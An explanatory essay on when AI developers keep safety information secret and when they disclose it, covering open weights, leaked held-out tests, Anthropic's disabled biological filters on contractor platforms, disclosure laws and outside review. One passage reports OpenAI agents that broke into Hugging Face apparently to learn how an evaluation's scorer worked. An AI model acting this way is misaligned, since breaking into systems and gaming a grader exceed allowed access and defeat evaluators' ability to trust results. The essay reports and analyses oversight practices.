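Anyone who has the file containing a model's weights can run the model on their own computers without contacting the developer. Copies of the file work as well as the original and don't expire. If the developer deletes the file from its website, existing copies remain, and their owners can pass them on. If a developer finds a fault in a model it hosts, it can change the model's filter for every user at once. But a corrected version of published weights reaches only the people who choose to install it, and attackers have no reason to do so.

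Filters, monitors and access limits run on the developer's servers, so they do not come with the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so if Anthropic published the weights of the more restricted model, it would also be publishing the less restricted one. A developer deciding whether to release weights should judge the model by what it can do with every safeguard off.

For a less capable model, the benefits of openness may outweigh the risk. Researchers can study published weights directly, as they did in the white-box experiments on image classifiers. Meta and the research group EleutherAI have released models openly. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. When a model's weights have been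 published, old copies remain in use even after a prompt fix.

Stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones, so developers have reason not to reveal how they guard them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) accepts this reason but concludes that companies could probably disclose somewhat more about their conduct without weakening their security. The transparency index supports that view. Anthropic and Google had cited security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both disclosed enough about their security practices to earn the index's point for that topic.

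Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its framework for catastrophic risks, discloses a gap in the company's security. In May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders controlled by a foreign state, from the attackers its security standard must stop. Hall and colleagues recommend such statements, which they call negative guarantees, so that people know what a system does not protect against. A spy service may also learn from the statement that it should recruit an employee, but it would probably have considered that already.

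### Held-out tests lose value with use

A *held-out test* is a set of questions that a developer keeps out of a model's training. If the questions leak into the training data, the model may learn to answer them correctly without becoming safer or more capable in general.

Suppose each use of a safety test exposes 2% of the questions that are still secret. After n uses, the share still secret is

0.98ⁿ,

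which is 67% after 20 uses and 36% after 50. If the model handles every exposed question correctly, then

measured failure rate = true failure rate × share still secret.

A model that fails 10% of the time would appear to fail 6.7% of the time after 20 uses of the test and 3.6% after 50. Unlike a cipher key, a worn-out test is slow to replace, because experts may need months to write new questions. Even without a leak, a developer that keeps choosing the best-scoring version of a model will gradually fit its models to the test.

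SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, lost much of its value in this way. The problems and their solutions came from public software projects, so they were hard to keep out of training data. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of them in training and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI had also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that passes a faulty test may be remembering the solution from its training data.

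Auditors could find those faults because they could read the problems. An equally faulty secret test might go uncorrected for years while a company relied on it to declare its models safe. Developers could reduce this risk by showing held-out tests to a few reviewers who have no part in training.

Developers sometimes fail to keep test material out of training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that some of its evaluations had leaked into training data. Models that can search the web may also find answers during a test. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran 11 problems with Claude Opus 4.6, the model still solved eight. Models may also try to learn how a test works. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke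 into Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand the evaluation's scorer.

### Who argues for secrecy, and who against

Park and Park, whose model favours open systems, write that AI companies have recently used security arguments to justify keeping their models secret. They cite Hall and colleagues, who include one of the Parks. In their introduction, Hall and colleagues attribute the arguments to "skeptics" of transparency, who say that too much of it could harm innovation, trade secrets, privacy, security and public safety. Hall and colleagues also say, as a separate point, that companies have generally preferred to hide how they collect data and train models. The citation is therefore weak evidence that AI companies make the security argument, though it does show that some people make it.

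Anthropic's policy lets it remove passages from its published risk reports to comply with the law, protect intellectual property or privacy, or withhold information that someone could use to cause harm. Anthropic promises to mark every redaction and to try to justify each one briefly, but it warns that many of the justifications will be very general. Readers may therefore be unable to tell whether a removed passage would have helped an attacker or a competitor.

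Official reports fall between the two positions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies sometimes must withhold information to protect trade secrets, but finds that policymakers and the public know little about how developers safeguard their most advanced models, especially those used only inside the companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more critical, expecting "security through obscurity" to fail for AI. It says companies can safely publish general facts about risks, particularly risks that other models have already demonstrated. It would let companies give sensitive commercial details to the government, provided the government can keep them secure.

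The case for secrecy is strongest while a gap in a safeguard is still open. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use switched off the blocking and the logging, so the company kept no record of what the filters would have caught. Many of the outside firms that vetted the contractors could not have screened out someone seeking a known weapon. If Anthropic had announced this before April, a dangerous person could have applied for a job with one of those firms.

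Anthropic published the details in August. By then the filters were running, and disclosing the details carried little risk. Anthropic said it disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. It had searched the old conversations with a newer model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of the others. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either harmful or legitimate purposes.

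The same episode supports the case against secrecy. In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a risk report that did not consider the contractors' platforms, so customers and regulators who relied on it could not have known that a safeguard was missing. Publishing the details would not have helped if nobody at the company had noticed the problem, but outsiders sometimes notice what a company misses. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had improperly obtained access to its models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, which ran without biological filters for about two weeks of that access. Anthropic cut the contractors off within 90 minutes of learning about their access.

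Members of Congress have also complained about unverifiable claims. Rep. Casar's office published a letter listing questions that Anthropic had not fully answered about three security incidents. The questions included which models and dates the company's review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. The answers would help lawmakers judge the review and would be little use to an attacker.

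In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments legally require developers to test their most capable models, bring in external evaluators, and disclose results, risks and incidents (Anthropic, 2026).

### What the laws require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lets them tell the public less than they tell officials. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety frameworks and reports on their riskiest models. They also publish summaries where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, but can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would make a safeguard less effective.

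California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

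New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and allows redactions. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident.

All of these rules let a company publish the general design of a filter and withhold its exact threshold. They differ mainly in who can check a redaction. The AI Office receives the full text from companies that sign the code. In California the company keeps the full text, so an official who doubts a redaction must first ask for the missing passage.

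### Showing the details to a few

The evaluation group METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the group saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence the public could not see. Readers had to trust METR's judgement of that evidence, but they no longer had only Anthropic's to rely on.

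METR later spent ten working days testing Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also used one source that it could not disclose, which made METR more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. It did not set out to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own policy.

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic has assessed that Mythos 5.1 is not such a model. A heavily redacted report about biological or cybersecurity safeguards therefore does not by itself trigger a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request one, but The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not done so.

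When a review takes place, the reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold because of the law or its legal rights. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their opinion on whether the redactions were reasonable.

Adding a few reviewers need not make a leak much more likely. Anthropic already shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. If each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the report in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

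1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18.1%.

Adding five reviewers as careful as the employees would raise the chance of a leak to 18.5%. If each reviewer were ten times as likely to leak as an employee, the chance would be 22.1%. The increase is small because so many people already have the report. It would be larger for a fact known to only three engineers, such as a filter's exact threshold, so reviewers should see such facts only when they need them.

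Reviewers who only read documents may miss a risk that the writers never considered, such as the contractors' platforms in February. Evaluators who work inside the company have a better chance of finding it, because they can compare the report with the systems it describes. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

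Illinois's SB 315 gives outside auditors a checking role. A company may hesitate to let auditors search widely if it expects to be punished for whatever they find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests reduced penalties, or sometimes immunity, for companies that find a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it. Serious or bad-faith violations would not qualify.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, involve more people than audits do. Participants can test a safeguard without seeing its design, and the company can fix the flaws they find before publishing them. For more advanced models, Anthropic aims for its own testers to become better at finding ways past its safeguards than all its bounty participants combined, which suggests that participants still find some that staff miss. But Hall and colleagues report that many AI companies' terms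 of service prohibit or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and that some developers have told researchers to redact their findings. As in Park and Park's model, such obstacles mainly discourage the people who would have reported what they found.
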